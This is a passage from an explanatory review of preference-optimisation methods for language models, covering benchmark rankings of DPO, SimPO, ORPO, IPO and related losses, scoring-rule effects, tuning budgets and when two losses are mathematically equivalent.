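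The variation between seeds is uncertain. Li found that the software had ignored the seed when ordering the training data, and 12 of the 20 variants each ended with the same loss in all five runs. Yet the reported accuracy of every variant differs between runs, which is hard to explain if the trained models were the same. After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods three times each at 1.5 billion parameters, and their ranking did not change. DPO's standard deviation fell from 2.3 points to 0.6.

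ORPO, the top-ranked variant, adds ordinary supervised training on the chosen response to its preference loss, and the runner-up, DPOP, penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability. They scored 53.9% and 53.6%, against 49.8% for DPO. Supervised training on correct solutions, without preference pairs, reached 54.4%. DPO does not constrain the chosen response's own probability, which may be a handicap in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct. However, Li found no pattern across families of variants, and these three results could be partly luck.

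### Answer format at larger scales

SimPO's first place at 7 billion parameters depends on how Li scored the answers. The strict rule accepts only a final answer in the required format, while the flexible rule extracts a number from the response.

| Method at 7 billion parameters | Strict scoring | Flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
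| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Supervised training | 76.4% | 80.3% |

KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad. Under flexible scoring, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth. Li attributes SimPO's higher strict score to excellent formatting, but the model may also have sometimes written another number after its formatted answer, causing the flexible rule to pick the wrong one. SimPO's strict lead over DPO is only 2 points on 1,319 problems, about 1.4 standard errors assuming the two scores are independent. Because of the seed fault, there is also effectively only one run per method.

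At 3 billion parameters, the untrained model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. Supervised training raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible one to 44.3%, and DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score further. Under strict scoring alone, two of the three methods therefore appear to improve the model, even though its ability to reach the right number fell by about 20 points. Formatting can't explain SimPO's deficit at 1.5 billion parameters, because the two scoring rules nearly agree there.

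Li attributes the change in ranking to model size. The 7-billion-parameter runs also differed in training only a small set of added weights, but this made little difference in a check at 3 billion parameters. All the models came from one family, Qwen 2.5, so the size at which the ranking changes may be specific to that family.

### Comparisons that tune every method

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave 17 algorithms equal tuning budgets, in more than 3,500 training runs. For each algorithm, they chose three settings and tried every combination of three values for each. They trained 2-billion-parameter models to summarise posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. The table gives selected win rates against the model before this training, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter model.

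| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Imitating the best of several samples | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

IPO's win rate matched DPO's on summaries but was 18 points lower in dialogue. With 200 test prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so there could still be a moderate gap in either direction on summaries. The dialogue gap is too large to be sampling error. In theory, IPO handles near-certain preferences better than DPO, but it showed no advantage on either task.

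Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge was right only 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, true win rates of 80% and 60% would appear as 62% and 54%, so real differences may be larger than the table shows. The best learning rate was usually the lowest they tried, so some methods might have improved with a lower one. Their version of DPO, unlike Li's, collected new preferences during training. They didn't test SimPO or ORPO.

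Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, come closer to a fair test of the losses alone. They trained on fixed preference pairs and tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each of eight losses. They also added a $\beta$ to two losses that lacked one, ORPO and ASFT. Tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. ASFT was then only slightly weaker than the other losses, but it would have looked much weaker without this change.

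The next table gives the tuned results. A 3-billion-parameter model generated the summaries, and the Arena-Hard scores are for an 8-billion-parameter model tested on that benchmark's 500 technical prompts.

| Loss | Compares the two responses? | Summaries | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Yes | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Yes | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Yes | 90.2% | 20.9% |
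| APO-Zero | No | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | No | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | No | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | No | 87.2% | 13.5% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that no method clearly beats DPO after tuning. SimPO scored 2.5 points higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, but each score has a margin of error of almost 2 points, so their conclusion is reasonable. IPO and DPO are practically tied, which suggests that IPO's large deficits in the two earlier comparisons came from something other than its squared loss, such as the settings or how the researchers collected the pairs.

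The clearest difference is between pairwise losses, which compare the two responses, and pointwise losses, which treat them separately. All four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones on Arena-Hard. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, so this would happen by chance one time in 70. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B. It didn't appear on the summaries, where nearly every method did well, and it was less consistent for the 3-billion-parameter model on harder tasks.

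Their explanation resembles the way prompt offsets can hurt pointwise reward models. A pointwise loss makes the model use capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together. This matters most when the task is hard enough to need that capacity and the model is good enough to use it.

Li compares the 20-variant result with Lucic and colleagues' 2018 study of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by trying to fool a second network. In that study, most of the proposed variants did not significantly outperform the original under controlled conditions. The parallel is plausible, because in both fields inventors choose the baseline and tune their own method. But Li tuned none of the variants, so Gorbatovski and colleagues' results support the parallel better.

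### Losses that differ only in form

Some of the variants may perform alike because they are closely related mathematically. In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) presents an algorithm that reduces a preference loss to three operations: adding a term to each response's score, multiplying the score gap by a weight, and applying an increasing function to the result. Of 33 methods, ten (counting DPO itself) reduce to the same form as DPO, including several derived from game theory. GRPO doesn't reduce to such a form, because its normalisation makes a pair's weight depend on the other responses in the group.

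Gaikwad calls losses equivalent if they rank responses in the same order and lead to the same ideal decisions, so equivalent losses can still train different models. The DPO group includes the conservative and robust losses for noisy labels, which have different target score gaps on the same data. SimPO and ORPO also share a form, since both rank responses by their average log-probability per token, but SimPO came last and ORPO first among Li's 20 variants, 15.7 points apart. ORPO's supervised term and SimPO's unsuitable $\beta$ could both contribute to that gap, and neither changes how the two losses rank responses.
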